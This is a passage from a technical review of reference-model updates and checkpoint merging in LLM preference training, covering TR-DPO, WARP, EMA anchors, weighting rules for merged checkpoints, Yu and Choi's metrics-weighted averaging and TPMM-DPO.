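The headline gain of 8.4 points is the hard update's margin on summaries at 6.9 billion parameters. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so the margin is roughly two standard errors above zero. The soft update lost the same comparison by 7.8 points, and at 12 billion parameters neither version beat DPO on summaries.

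The gains on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters are larger, although these runs used different settings, $a = 0.8$ and τ = 32. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones for a model built from Llama-3-Base. For Llama-3-Instruct, it rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the base model improved from 15.9% to 21.3% with soft updates and 20.2% with hard ones, but the instruct model barely changed under hard updates. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up the team copied, so implementation differences may explain part of the gap.

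The most relevant evidence on late degradation compares answer quality with distance from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a range of β values and had GPT-4 rate the answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL divergence, ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed reference, and TR-DPO, which uses a moving one, gave similar quality. At higher divergence, ordinary DPO began to decline while TR-DPO was still improving, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β in ordinary DPO also lets the policy move further from the SFT model, but it did not match TR-DPO's quality.

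In DPO, a moving reference model takes more memory and computation than a fixed one. The loss uses only the reference model's log-probabilities for the responses in the dataset, so with a fixed reference, a developer can compute them once and unload the model. A moving reference has to process every batch and stay in memory, which takes another 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### EMA anchors in reinforcement learning

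In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses throughout training, so a fixed reference model, or anchor, is usually kept in memory. Replacing that anchor with an EMA needs no extra set of parameters.

The first of WARP's three merging stages uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy as the anchor for the KL penalty. Ramé and colleagues update this anchor after every step with a rate of 0.01. Without a KL penalty, their policy reached a KL divergence of 200 from the SFT model within about 1,000 steps. With the SFT model as anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. The policy with the EMA anchor matched the β = 0.01 run at low KL and kept improving after that run had stalled.

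Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out when such an anchor is stable. Close to the anchor, the gradient of the KL penalty is approximately the lag, meaning the difference between the policy's parameters and the anchor's, multiplied by the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a change in each direction of parameter space affects the policy's outputs. Take one direction with Fisher eigenvalue λ, a learning rate η and a steady push $g$ from the reward. The lag δ then follows

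$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - a - \eta\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \eta g .$$

The lag settles only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue must satisfy $\eta\beta\lambda_{\max} < 2 - a$. Zhang and Ba write the right-hand side as one plus the EMA's decay coefficient, $1-a$. If $\eta\beta\lambda$ is above $1-a$ but below this limit, the lag swings back and forth before settling.

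The same equation gives the speed of the policy once the lag has settled:

$$\eta g \cdot \frac{a}{a + \eta\beta\lambda}.$$

A fixed anchor has $a = 0$, so the policy eventually stops. With an EMA anchor, the policy slows down but keeps moving as long as the push continues. If $\eta\beta\lambda$ is 0.01, an update rate of 0.01 halves the policy's speed, while a rate of 0.6 reduces it by only 2%. So if the push comes from a flaw in the reward, an EMA anchor delays the damage but does not prevent it.

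Zhang and Ba tested their anchor on tasks with checkable answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. Average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 31.2% with a fixed anchor to 34.8% with an EMA. Their full method also estimates the KL divergence more precisely by calculating it exactly for the most probable next tokens and sampling from the rest. Adding this estimator raised accuracy to between 36.4% and 42.5%, depending on the variant. The anchor therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 11.3 points gained by the best version. They also report a gain in mathematics, where the EMA anchor raised accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%.

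These tasks reward correct answers rather than human preferences, so they do not test whether an EMA anchor protects against a flawed preference objective. The form of the penalty may also matter. Zhang and Ba applied it to each token separately and found that this worked much better than penalising whole responses, which DPO does implicitly.

### How far the reference model lags behind

An EMA with update rate $a$ gives the current parameters a weight of $a$, those from one step ago $a(1-a)$, and so on. The average age of the parameters in it is

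$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} j\,a(1-a)^j = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

updates. A hard update every τ steps gives an average age of $(\tau-1)/2$ steps.

| Reference model | Average age in steps |
|---|---|
| TR-DPO, soft, $a = 0.8$ (Llama 3) | 0.25 |
| TR-DPO, soft, $a = 0.6$ (Pythia) | 0.67 |
| TR-DPO, hard, τ = 32 (Llama 3) | 15.5 |
| WARP, $a = 0.01$ | 99 |
| TR-DPO, hard, τ = 512 (Pythia) | 255.5 |
| Zhang and Ba, $a = 0.01$, every 10 steps | about 990 |

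The soft updates in TR-DPO do very little averaging. At $a = 0.6$, the latest three sets of parameters make up 94% of the reference model. The policy and the reference model stay so close that each preference pair's influence on training should remain near its starting value throughout. TR-DPO is therefore evidence for updating the reference model during training, but not for merging checkpoints into it. Its best settings don't identify an ideal age for the reference model either. On the smallest Pythia model, a reference age of less than one step and one of 256 steps both beat ordinary DPO.

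WARP and Zhang and Ba's method average over a substantial stretch of training, but their anchors also keep much of the starting model for a long time. With a rate of 0.01 and an update every ten steps, the starting model still has 37% of the weight after 1,000 steps. In a short run, such an anchor is between a fixed reference and a moving one. The reported settings use references that differ too much in age to show whether an average makes a better reference than a single old checkpoint.

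*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) allows the reference model to be either fixed or a slow EMA. The method also gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs and rewards well-structured reasoning, so its overall advantage over DPO is weak evidence that a moving reference helps.

### Should the reference follow the latest policy?

TR-DPO moves the reference model forward to reduce over-optimisation. *TPMM-DPO* instead uses a weighted merge of earlier policies as the reference, to avoid passing on the latest policy's errors. These two rationales cannot both hold for every kind of error.

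*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives strong theoretical support for moving the reference when the reward is correct. It studies coverage, which is how often a policy produces the best available response. A model can lose coverage while its average reward rises. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13. The average reward is 0.80. A small step of plain policy-gradient training raises this average but makes the best response slightly less likely, because the second-best response is so common that the step boosts it much more.

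Huang's team construct a problem in which this decline continues until the best response has almost vanished. Although the starting model produces that response at least one time in six, the number of training steps needed to come within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not help, because it must be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the decline only after most of the coverage has gone. They add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse.

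Their remedy is a strong penalty towards the latest policy, with the reference reset after each round. Each round then makes a small and fairly easy improvement, and the improvements add up. The guarantee holds only if training solves every round accurately. With $T$ rounds and a starting model that needs $C$ samples on average to produce a best response, the KL divergence from each round's exact solution must be at most

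$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)} .$$

For $C = 6$ this is about 0.00007 with four rounds and 0.000008 with ten. Huang and colleagues say that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, and their analysis supports solving each round more thoroughly. By that standard, a copy every 512 steps is better than a soft update that trails the policy by less than one step.

The theory does not cover wrong labels, but their effect can be worked out from the exact solution it shares with DPO, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. If the latest policy always becomes the reference, the rewards accumulate, and ten rounds multiply the SFT model's probabilities by $\exp((r_1 + \dots + r_{10})/\beta)$ before rescaling. With a fixed SFT reference, only the latest round's reward counts. Using a uniform average of the SFT model and all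 earlier policies as the reference falls in between. With this average, if the model's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters apart from the rescaling, a reward that stays the same in every round has a total weight of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1t$ after $t$ rounds.

Suppose a judge is biased towards long answers, so that in every round $r/\beta$ is 0.3 higher for the worse of two responses. The SFT model gives both responses the same probability. Each round's labels also contain a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1. After ten rounds, the three references lead to very different policies.

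| Reference model | Weight on what all rounds share | Standard deviation from fresh errors | Odds of the worse response, from the bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1 | 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Uniform average of the SFT model and earlier policies | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Latest policy | 10 | 3.2 | 20 to 1 |

If the errors are independent from round to round, the latest policy is the best reference. Its useful signal is 3.2 times as large as the noise, compared with 2.4 times for the average and 1 for the SFT model. If the error is the same in every round, using the latest policy as the reference turns a slight bias into a strong one. The average limits this, but it weakens correct preferences that also persist across rounds by the same factor.

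The choice of reference therefore depends on where the labels come from. A developer who collects new human judgements, or corrects the reward model between rounds, has good reason to update the reference. If one automatic judge supplies all the labels, an older or merged reference is safer, although stopping after fewer rounds would have a similar effect.

A fixed reference also preserves skills that the training objective neglects. In *LAPO*, Gan and Zhu (2026) combine a frozen SFT model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, averaging the two models' scores for each possible next token. The SFT model followed the required answer format better in eight of nine combinations of model size and dataset, and the trained policy gave more correct answers in eight of the nine. On a mathematics benchmark, the combined model was 7 to 15% more accurate than GRPO with a KL penalty. Results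 were always somewhat worse when Gan and Zhu used the original instruct model as the frozen model instead, so the benefit came from what the SFT model in particular had learned. The method requires running two models for each token, as any ensemble of two does, unless the developer trains a single model to imitate the combination.

### Restarting from a merged model

Changing the reference model affects the policy only through later training, whereas a restart changes the policy directly. Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) is a simple example of a restart. It keeps an EMA of the policy during reinforcement learning and starts the next stretch of training from it, but does not use it as the reference model.

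WARP builds its starting points more elaborately. In its second stage, Ramé and colleagues train two policies from the same starting model, differing only in the order of the prompts, and merge the changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that training made to the parameters. They use spherical interpolation,

$$\delta = \frac{\sin[(1-u)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[u\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2 ,$$

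where Ω is the angle between the two changes and $u$ is the share given to the second. They found the angle to be close to 90 degrees. An ordinary average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either of them, so it pulls the merged model back towards the start. Spherical interpolation with $u = 0.5$ gives each change a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which keeps the full length. In the experiments it produced higher rewards at a slightly higher KL divergence, whereas ordinary averaging mainly lowered the divergence.

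The third stage moves the merged model partway back, keeping 30% of the change, and the result becomes the starting point of the next round. This works because it reduces the KL divergence proportionally more than the gain in reward. Under a linear approximation, keeping 30% of the change leaves at most 30% of the divergence, while in the experiments more than 30% of the reward gain remained. Keeping 50% worked better for models that ended far from the SFT model, and 30% worked better for those that stayed closer.

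Ramé's team ran five rounds of WARP and compared the merged model from each round with Mixtral, a larger open model. Each rater's preference counted for 0.5 to 1.5 points, positive for WARP and negative for Mixtral, so a positive average means that raters preferred WARP's model overall.

| Model | Average score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| One policy with an EMA anchor | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 |
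| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 |

The model stopped improving after the third round. By then the two policies had trained for a total of 46,000 steps, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run. All five rounds took 66,000 steps. The comparison therefore does not show that merging works better than training one policy with the same compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the third-round model scored 66.8% and Google's Gemma 1.1 release scored 55.6%, but the two models differ in many ways besides merging.

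WARP may not suit every task. In their search experiment, Zhang and Ba found that WARP averaged 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. They attribute the gap to WARP's KL penalty, which applies to whole responses and so penalises each token based on everything that follows it.

The restarts also failed to remove a bias towards long answers, which reward models often favour. WARP's third-round policies wrote longer answers than its first-round policies at the same KL divergence, even though every round had begun by discarding 70% of the previous change. Ramé and colleagues reduced the problem by merging two policies, one trained with a penalty on length and one without. The merged model wrote shorter answers and balanced reward and divergence better. The improvement came from a policy trained with a different objective, which no checkpoint from the original run could have supplied.

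## Choosing checkpoints and weighting them by a fixed rule

A developer who merges checkpoints by a fixed rule makes four choices: how much of the run to cover, how far apart to space the checkpoints, how many to use and how to weight them. The first three depend on one another, because $k$ checkpoints spaced $s$ steps apart cover $(k-1)s$ steps. Five checkpoints saved every 500 steps, for example, cover 2,000 steps. If the training software saves checkpoints often enough, the developer can make all four choices after the run ends.

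Most of the evidence comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and usually improves until the end. In preference training, the model often peaks earlier, so the usual practice of merging the latest checkpoints needs more care.

### Window, spacing and number

*WSM* compared merge settings on a model with 16 billion parameters and found that the window, the length of training covered by the merge, mattered more than the spacing or number of checkpoints. Longer windows gave better results, with diminishing returns. Within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens, the average benchmark score changed as follows:

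| Checkpoints merged | Spacing in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 billion | 63.63 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 63.78 |
| 4 | 20 billion | 63.36 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 62.77 |
| 1 | no merge | 60.33 |

Merging four checkpoints gives most of the gain, and merging sixteen does no better than merging eight. The improvement from one checkpoint to two is harder to interpret, because the single checkpoint scored 15 points lower on language tasks but at most 2 points lower in every other category.

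Kaddour (2022) proposed latest weight averaging (LAWA) in *Stop Wasting My Time!*. LAWA takes a uniform average of the $k$ latest checkpoints, which are saved once per pass through the data. Averaging six checkpoints worked well for both an image classifier and a small language model, but averaging more than sixteen made the results worse. Averaging during the first phase of training also hurt the results, because the parameters were still changing too quickly.

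LAWA always ends the window at the latest checkpoint. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, instead tested choosing checkpoints by validation score. They worked in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model trained for a long time can lose some of its abilities. They trained three branches from a shared starting point and merged checkpoints from each. Merging the four best from each branch gave an average of 68.96, compared with 68.35 for the four latest and 68.60 for every saved checkpoint.

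Choosing by score probably helps less than these figures suggest, because the validation signal used to select the checkpoints overlaps with the reported scores. But in a preference run that has passed its peak, the latest checkpoints may be the worst, so ending the window earlier could matter more. Finding the peak requires a good measure of quality, and Barla and colleagues' experiments showed that the loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor one.

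### Four rules and their weights

Number the checkpoints from 1 for the oldest to $k$ for the newest, so that checkpoint $j$ has an age of $k-j$ save intervals. The four common rules are:

- **Uniform:** $w_j = 1/k$.
- **Linear:** $w_j = \dfrac{2j}{k(k+1)}$, so the weights rise in equal steps.
- **Exponential:** $w_j \propto r^{\,k-j}$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and each checkpoint gets $r$ times the weight of the next newer one.
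- **1-minus-square-root:** $w_j \propto 1-\sqrt{(k-j)/k}$.

For the last two, the developer divides each value by the total so that the weights sum to one. The table gives the results for five checkpoints, with $r = 0.5$. The scatter column is $\sum_j w_j^2$, the variance of the merged model relative to that of a single checkpoint if the checkpoints' errors are independent.

| Rule | Oldest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Newest | Average age | Scatter |
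|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.258 | 0.516 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 1-minus-square-root | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.246 | 0.444 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

An EMA computed from the same five checkpoints gives different weights, because the oldest checkpoint takes whatever weight is left over. This makes little difference at an update rate of 0.5. But a slow EMA over a short window favours the oldest checkpoint, which gets 41% of the weight at a rate of 0.2.

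Huang, Tian and colleagues prove that uniform weights minimise variance if every selected checkpoint has the same total covariance with the selected set. This condition does not quite hold within one run, since checkpoints at the ends of the window have fewer close neighbours than those in the middle. However, using uniform weights anyway increases the variance only slightly. With five checkpoints and a correlation of 0.37 between neighbours, uniform weights give a relative variance of 0.359, compared with 0.350 for the best possible weights.

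The case for favouring recent checkpoints therefore depends on drift. Suppose each checkpoint scatters with variance 1 around a centre that moves 0.5 per save, and the centre has just reached the optimum. The expected squared error is 1.20 for the uniform average and 0.53 for the exponential average, which lags less. If the centre has instead passed the optimum by 1, the errors are 0.20 for the uniform average and 0.69 for the exponential average. Recency weights suit a run that is still improving, but can increase the error in a run that has passed the optimum.

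### Two rules with the same name

Two almost opposite rules go by the name "1-minus-square-root". The one in the table applies the formula to the weights. *WSM* instead applies it to a learning-rate schedule and works out which weights would imitate that schedule. Any merge is the oldest checkpoint plus scaled-down versions of the changes that followed:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} u_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}), \qquad u_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j .$$

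Each change has a strength $u_i$ equal to the total weight of the checkpoints that include it. A developer can choose the strengths and then solve for the weights, which are $w_k = u_k$ for the newest checkpoint, $w_1 = 1-u_2$ for the oldest, and $w_i = u_i - u_{i+1}$ for those in between.

A linear decay with strengths of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives five equal weights. A 1-minus-square-root decay falls quickly at first, with strengths of 0.553, 0.368, 0.225 and 0.106. This gives weights of 0.447, 0.185, 0.142, 0.120 and 0.106, from the oldest checkpoint to the newest. The weighted average age is 2.75 intervals, compared with 1.06 for the rule in the table. A developer copying a published recipe should therefore check whether it gives the most weight to the oldest or the newest checkpoints.

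The merge imitates a falling learning rate exactly only for the updates the run made, and a run with a falling learning rate would have made different updates. *QAM* (2026) proves that no fixed set of weights can fully remove this error, because two smooth, strongly convex losses can produce the same checkpoints, gradients and loss values but lead to different endpoints under the schedule the merge is meant to imitate.

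### How much the rule matters

In pre-training comparisons, uniform weights mostly perform as well as the alternatives, or nearly as well. In the 16-billion-parameter experiments, *WSM* reports average scores of 64.06 for the weights that imitate 1-minus-square-root decay, 63.95 for a uniform average and 63.01 for an EMA. An ordinary run with a decaying learning rate scored 62.67.

Uniform weights also did better than exponential ones in two other studies, but the exponential rules tested were at opposite extremes. Kaddour gave the newest checkpoint 90% of the weight, so the exponential average was close to that checkpoint alone, and it still did only slightly worse than the uniform average. *Extra-Merge* (2026) used update rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per checkpoint, which over a long run give average checkpoint ages of nine and four save intervals. An average that old lags well behind a model that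 is still learning. Neither result rules out an exponential average with a moderate rate.

Huang, Tian and colleagues weighted checkpoints by their validation rank instead of their age. Equal weights scored 68.96. Three unequal schemes, one favouring the better checkpoints and two favouring the worse, scored between 68.80 and 68.89. Changing the weights moved the score by at most 0.16 points, while changing which checkpoints were merged moved it by up to 0.61.

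Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, also settled on a uniform average, taken over the last four checkpoints, because it performed well, was simple and needed little storage. They continued training small models on long documents at a constant learning rate, and compared uniform, exponential and recency-weighted merges. Merging closed most of the gap to a model trained with a decaying rate. Across 25 combinations of training budgets for one model size, the uniform average closely matched the decayed models.

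### Recent merges in pre-training

Large developers now merge checkpoints routinely, with very different settings. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes a 688-billion-parameter model whose released base version merges the last six checkpoints. These are 25 optimiser steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart, and their weights follow the recency version of the 1-minus-square-root rule. With age divided by six, the newest checkpoint gets 39% of the weight and the newest two get 62%. The weighted average age of the checkpoints is only about 34 steps.

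This window covers about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of pre-training. Checkpoints this close together share much of their scatter, so merging them can cancel only the part that changes quickly. SK Telecom reports that the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but gives no figures.

NVIDIA's windows are much longer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run of 20 trillion tokens with a checkpoint every 25 billion. During training, the team monitored progress with merges covering 500 billion tokens, weighted to imitate learning-rate decay, as it had for *Nemotron 3 Super*. At the end, it compared many merges, varying the window from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens and placing the checkpoints in sequential, random or reversed order. It chose a 500-billion-token merge that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. Although each candidate follows a fixed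 rule, choosing among so many partly tunes the merge to the benchmarks.

Merging does not always help. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 merges of a 31.6-billion-parameter model but kept an unmerged checkpoint. They took checkpoints from three late stages of training: the main learning-rate decay, a stretch at a constant low rate, and a final decay to zero. The merges included uniform averages, exponential averages with rates from 0.2 to 0.8, blends of two checkpoints, and an average of three checkpoints chosen by score.

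The retained checkpoint is from iteration 1,056,000, at the end of the constant-rate stage. The table compares it with four merges. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Model | English bits per byte | German bits per byte | English accuracy | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected checkpoint | 0.4390 | 0.3656 | 77.39% | 80.10% |
| 16 checkpoints up to the selected one, exponential (0.8) | 0.4397 | 0.3641 | 77.37% | 80.27% |
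| 13 checkpoints from the final stage, uniform | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.28% | 80.34% |
| The same 13, exponential (0.8) | 0.4394 | 0.3637 | 77.25% | 80.32% |
| Last two of the final stage, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.22% | 80.30% |

The merges improved German slightly and made English slightly worse. The German gain probably came mostly from the 300 billion tokens of extra training in the final stage rather than from averaging. The last merge in the table is almost entirely the final checkpoint, yet it predicts German text as well as the average of thirteen checkpoints.

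The fairest test is the merge of 16 checkpoints that ends at the selected one, because it uses no later training. It raised German accuracy by 0.17 points and lowered English accuracy by 0.02. A small effect is expected because the learning rate had already fallen to a hundredth of its peak, leaving little variation between checkpoints to average out. *WSM* likewise found no gain from merging checkpoints saved during a decay.

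### Weights set by hand after reinforcement learning

Some developers choose the weights to balance particular skills. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) does this in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. It starts from a checkpoint that was itself a merge and continues training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Two later checkpoints were better at calling software functions and answering questions from company documents, but slightly worse at competition mathematics. In the final merge, the starting checkpoint has 30% of the weight and the later two have 30% and 40%.

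This resembles merging to counter late degradation, because the older checkpoint restores a skill that further training had weakened. The developers knew which skill to recover and could measure it directly. A drop in general response quality is harder to measure, so it gives less guidance on how to set the weights.

### Metrics-Weighted Averaging

A rule can also take the weights from a measurement of each checkpoint. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, give more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss. Their formula is

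$$w_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i \phi_i}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{p^{\,q^{\,m_j}}}{\ell_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the training loss of checkpoint $j$ and $m_j$ is its rank, starting from 0 for the lowest loss. The penalty factor $p$, normally below 1, reduces the weight of lower-ranked checkpoints. The power factor $q$, above 1, makes the penalty grow faster with rank.

Take three checkpoints with losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, and let $p = 0.7$ and, for illustration, $q = 2$.

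| Training loss | Rank | Penalty $p^{q^m}$ | $\phi$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The weights are unequal almost entirely because of the ranking. With $p = 1$, the penalty disappears and the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. With the penalty but without dividing by the loss, they are 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17. Three checkpoints whose losses differed by only 0.001 would therefore get nearly the same weights as in the table, even if their order was due to chance.

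A second version uses the number of training steps instead of the inverse loss and ranks the latest checkpoint first. With $p = 1$, each weight is proportional to the step number, which is a mild form of the linear rule.

Yu and Choi set $q$ by hand, try several values of $p$, and keep the one that scores best. Their rule therefore has one tuned parameter, and they do not use gradients to adjust individual weights. They argue that this makes the search manageable, since ten free weights would leave nine numbers to tune.

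In preference training, the loss can keep falling after response quality has peaked, so this rule may put the most weight on checkpoints that have over-optimised.

### The preference-training experiment

Yu and Choi tested the method on Gemma-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They trained only LoRA adapters and left the original model fixed. Training made three passes through the data in 28,641 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

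They first tried uniform averages of the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 checkpoints before the final one. They then tried wider spacing for the best of these, and applied the loss-based and step-based weights to the best-performing averages. The best merge used five checkpoints 3,000 steps apart, so it spanned 12,000 steps, or 42% of the run.

The combined score gives half its weight to ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements about minority groups. The other half goes to two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. MC1 measures how often the model ranks the one correct answer highest, and MC2 measures the total probability it gives to the true answers.

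| Model | ToxiGen | MC1 (correct out of 817) | MC2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.5128 | 0.2901 (237) | 0.4583 | 0.4435 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.5553 | 0.3244 (265) | 0.5102 | 0.4863 |
| Last checkpoint in the merge | 0.5553 | 0.3268 (267) | 0.5114 | 0.4872 |
| Uniform average | 0.5553 | 0.3354 (274) | 0.5105 | 0.4891 |
| Loss-weighted, $p = 1.0$ | 0.5553 | 0.3354 (274) | 0.5121 | 0.4895 |
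| Loss-weighted, $p = 0.9$ | 0.5543 | 0.3439 (281) | 0.5143 | 0.4917 |
| Loss-weighted, $p = 0.8$ | 0.5543 | 0.3366 (275) | 0.5132 | 0.4896 |
| Loss-weighted, $p = 0.7$ | 0.5543 | 0.3452 (282) | 0.5142 | 0.4920 |

The uniform average improved on the final checkpoint by 0.0028, and the best loss-weighted merge added another 0.0029. Most of the second gain came from eight more correct answers on MC1, while ToxiGen fell slightly. A net gain of eight could easily be due to chance. For example, if 24 answers changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, random changes would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

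The scores also change erratically with the penalty. Lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 results in six fewer correct answers on MC1, but lowering it again to 0.7 results in seven more than at 0.8. A real benefit from weighting would more likely rise and fall smoothly.

An accidental replication shows how large the noise is. When Yu and Choi later rescored the same final checkpoint on different hardware, its combined score rose from 0.4863 to 0.4898, and it answered seven more MC1 questions correctly. The 0.0035 rise in combined score is larger than the gain from loss weighting.

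The window, spacing and penalty were selected on the same benchmarks used to report the results, which favours the winning merge. The uniform average had fewer settings to tune, so the weighted rule had more chances to come out ahead by luck. Neither benchmark measures whether people prefer the model's responses. The run also shows no clear late degradation for merging to repair, since the final checkpoint was only 0.0009 below the last one in the merge.

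Yu and Choi also tested three more elaborate merging methods on the second hardware set-up. These were spherical interpolation, which WARP also uses; TIES, which removes small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their direction; and DARE-TIES, which first drops some changes at random. On the preference task, all merges made with these methods scored below the final checkpoint, by 0.3% to 2.1%. Yu and Choi did not rescore the uniform and loss-weighted merges on that hardware, so the two groups of methods can be compared only by their differences from the final checkpoint.

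### The mathematics and instruction experiments

The clearest gain in Yu and Choi's study comes from supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A loss-weighted merge of ten checkpoints scored 22.8% on two sets of school problems combined, compared with 22.4% for the final checkpoint and 21.7% for the last checkpoint in the merge. The abstract describes the gain as up to 5% over a uniform average, but in the detailed results 5.05% is the relative gain over the last merged checkpoint, equal to 1.1 percentage points.

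The step-based rule with $p = 1$ scored 22.6% on the same problems, close to the loss-based rule. Step-based weights did worse in the preference experiment, where none reached the top five. With only two checkpoints, weighted averages at best barely beat uniform ones, and often did worse.

In a third experiment, on general instruction data, loss weighting also gave a lower validation loss than the matching uniform average, and DARE-TIES did better than loss weighting in some cases. The ranking of merging methods therefore changed with the task, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences on the preference benchmarks.

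### Merging LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters need extra care because averaging their parameters differs from averaging the changes they make to the model. LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices, called low-rank factors. A developer can average the products, or average each factor separately and then multiply the averages.

In the simplest case, each factor is a single number. If one checkpoint has factors (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), both change the weight by 3, so the average change is 3. Averaging the factors gives (2, 2), whose product is 4, so the merged model changes the weight more than either checkpoint did.

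For any number of checkpoints, the two procedures are related by

$$\sum_j w_jB_jA_j = \bar B\bar A + \sum_j w_j(B_j-\bar B)(A_j-\bar A),$$

where $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the weighted averages of the factors. The last term is the error from averaging them separately. It shrinks with the square of the distance between checkpoints, so it is often negligible for close neighbours. With factors (1, 3) and (1.1, 2.9), averaging the products gives 3.095 and averaging the factors gives 3.0975.

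The factors from separate runs can even cancel out completely, as in the two-parameter network described earlier. Checkpoints from one run are unlikely to differ so much.

To average the products exactly, a developer can multiply out each adapter, add it to the original weights and then merge the full models. Placing the factors side by side in one larger adapter gives the same result but needs a higher rank. For example, five adapters of rank 16 make one of rank 80. Compressing it back to rank 16 saves memory but makes the average approximate again.

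Averaging adapters can also go wrong in iterative DPO if each round merges its adapter into the model and then starts a new one, because the adapters are then changes to different models. Suppose the first round raises a weight by 2 and the second raises it by another 1. The two checkpoints are 2 and 3 above the original, so their average is 2.5 above it. Averaging the two adapters and adding the result to the original model gives an increase of only 1.5.

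Yu and Choi describe their merging as "parameter-wise", so it is unclear whether they averaged the factors or their products. Their learning rate in the preference experiment was only one millionth, so the two procedures probably gave similar models. But the differences they measured were also small, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which procedure they used.

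## Learning the weights from preference data

Yu and Choi's rule has one parameter to tune. Fu and Xue's *TPMM-DPO* (May 2026) instead fits a weight for each checkpoint by gradient descent on preference pairs. TPMM stands for "trajectory-aware preference-guided model merging". The method merges the models from earlier rounds of iterative DPO and uses the result as the reference model for the next round. The final model is the last round's policy, not a merge, so the learned weights affect it only through its training loss.

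### How a round works

The first round is ordinary DPO with the SFT model as the reference. Each later round has four steps:

1. Freeze the models that the trajectory has produced so far.
2. Give each model $k$ a free number $a_k$, and convert these numbers into weights with the softmax function, $w_k = e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. The weights are then always positive and sum to one.
3. Adjust the free numbers by gradient descent on preference pairs, leaving the models themselves unchanged.
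4. Use the merged model as the reference, and train the policy on the round's pairs with the DPO loss.

The objective in step 3 is to minimise

$$J(a) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_{\text{m}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{m}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{preference loss}} \;-\; \lambda H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_k w_k\log w_k ,$$

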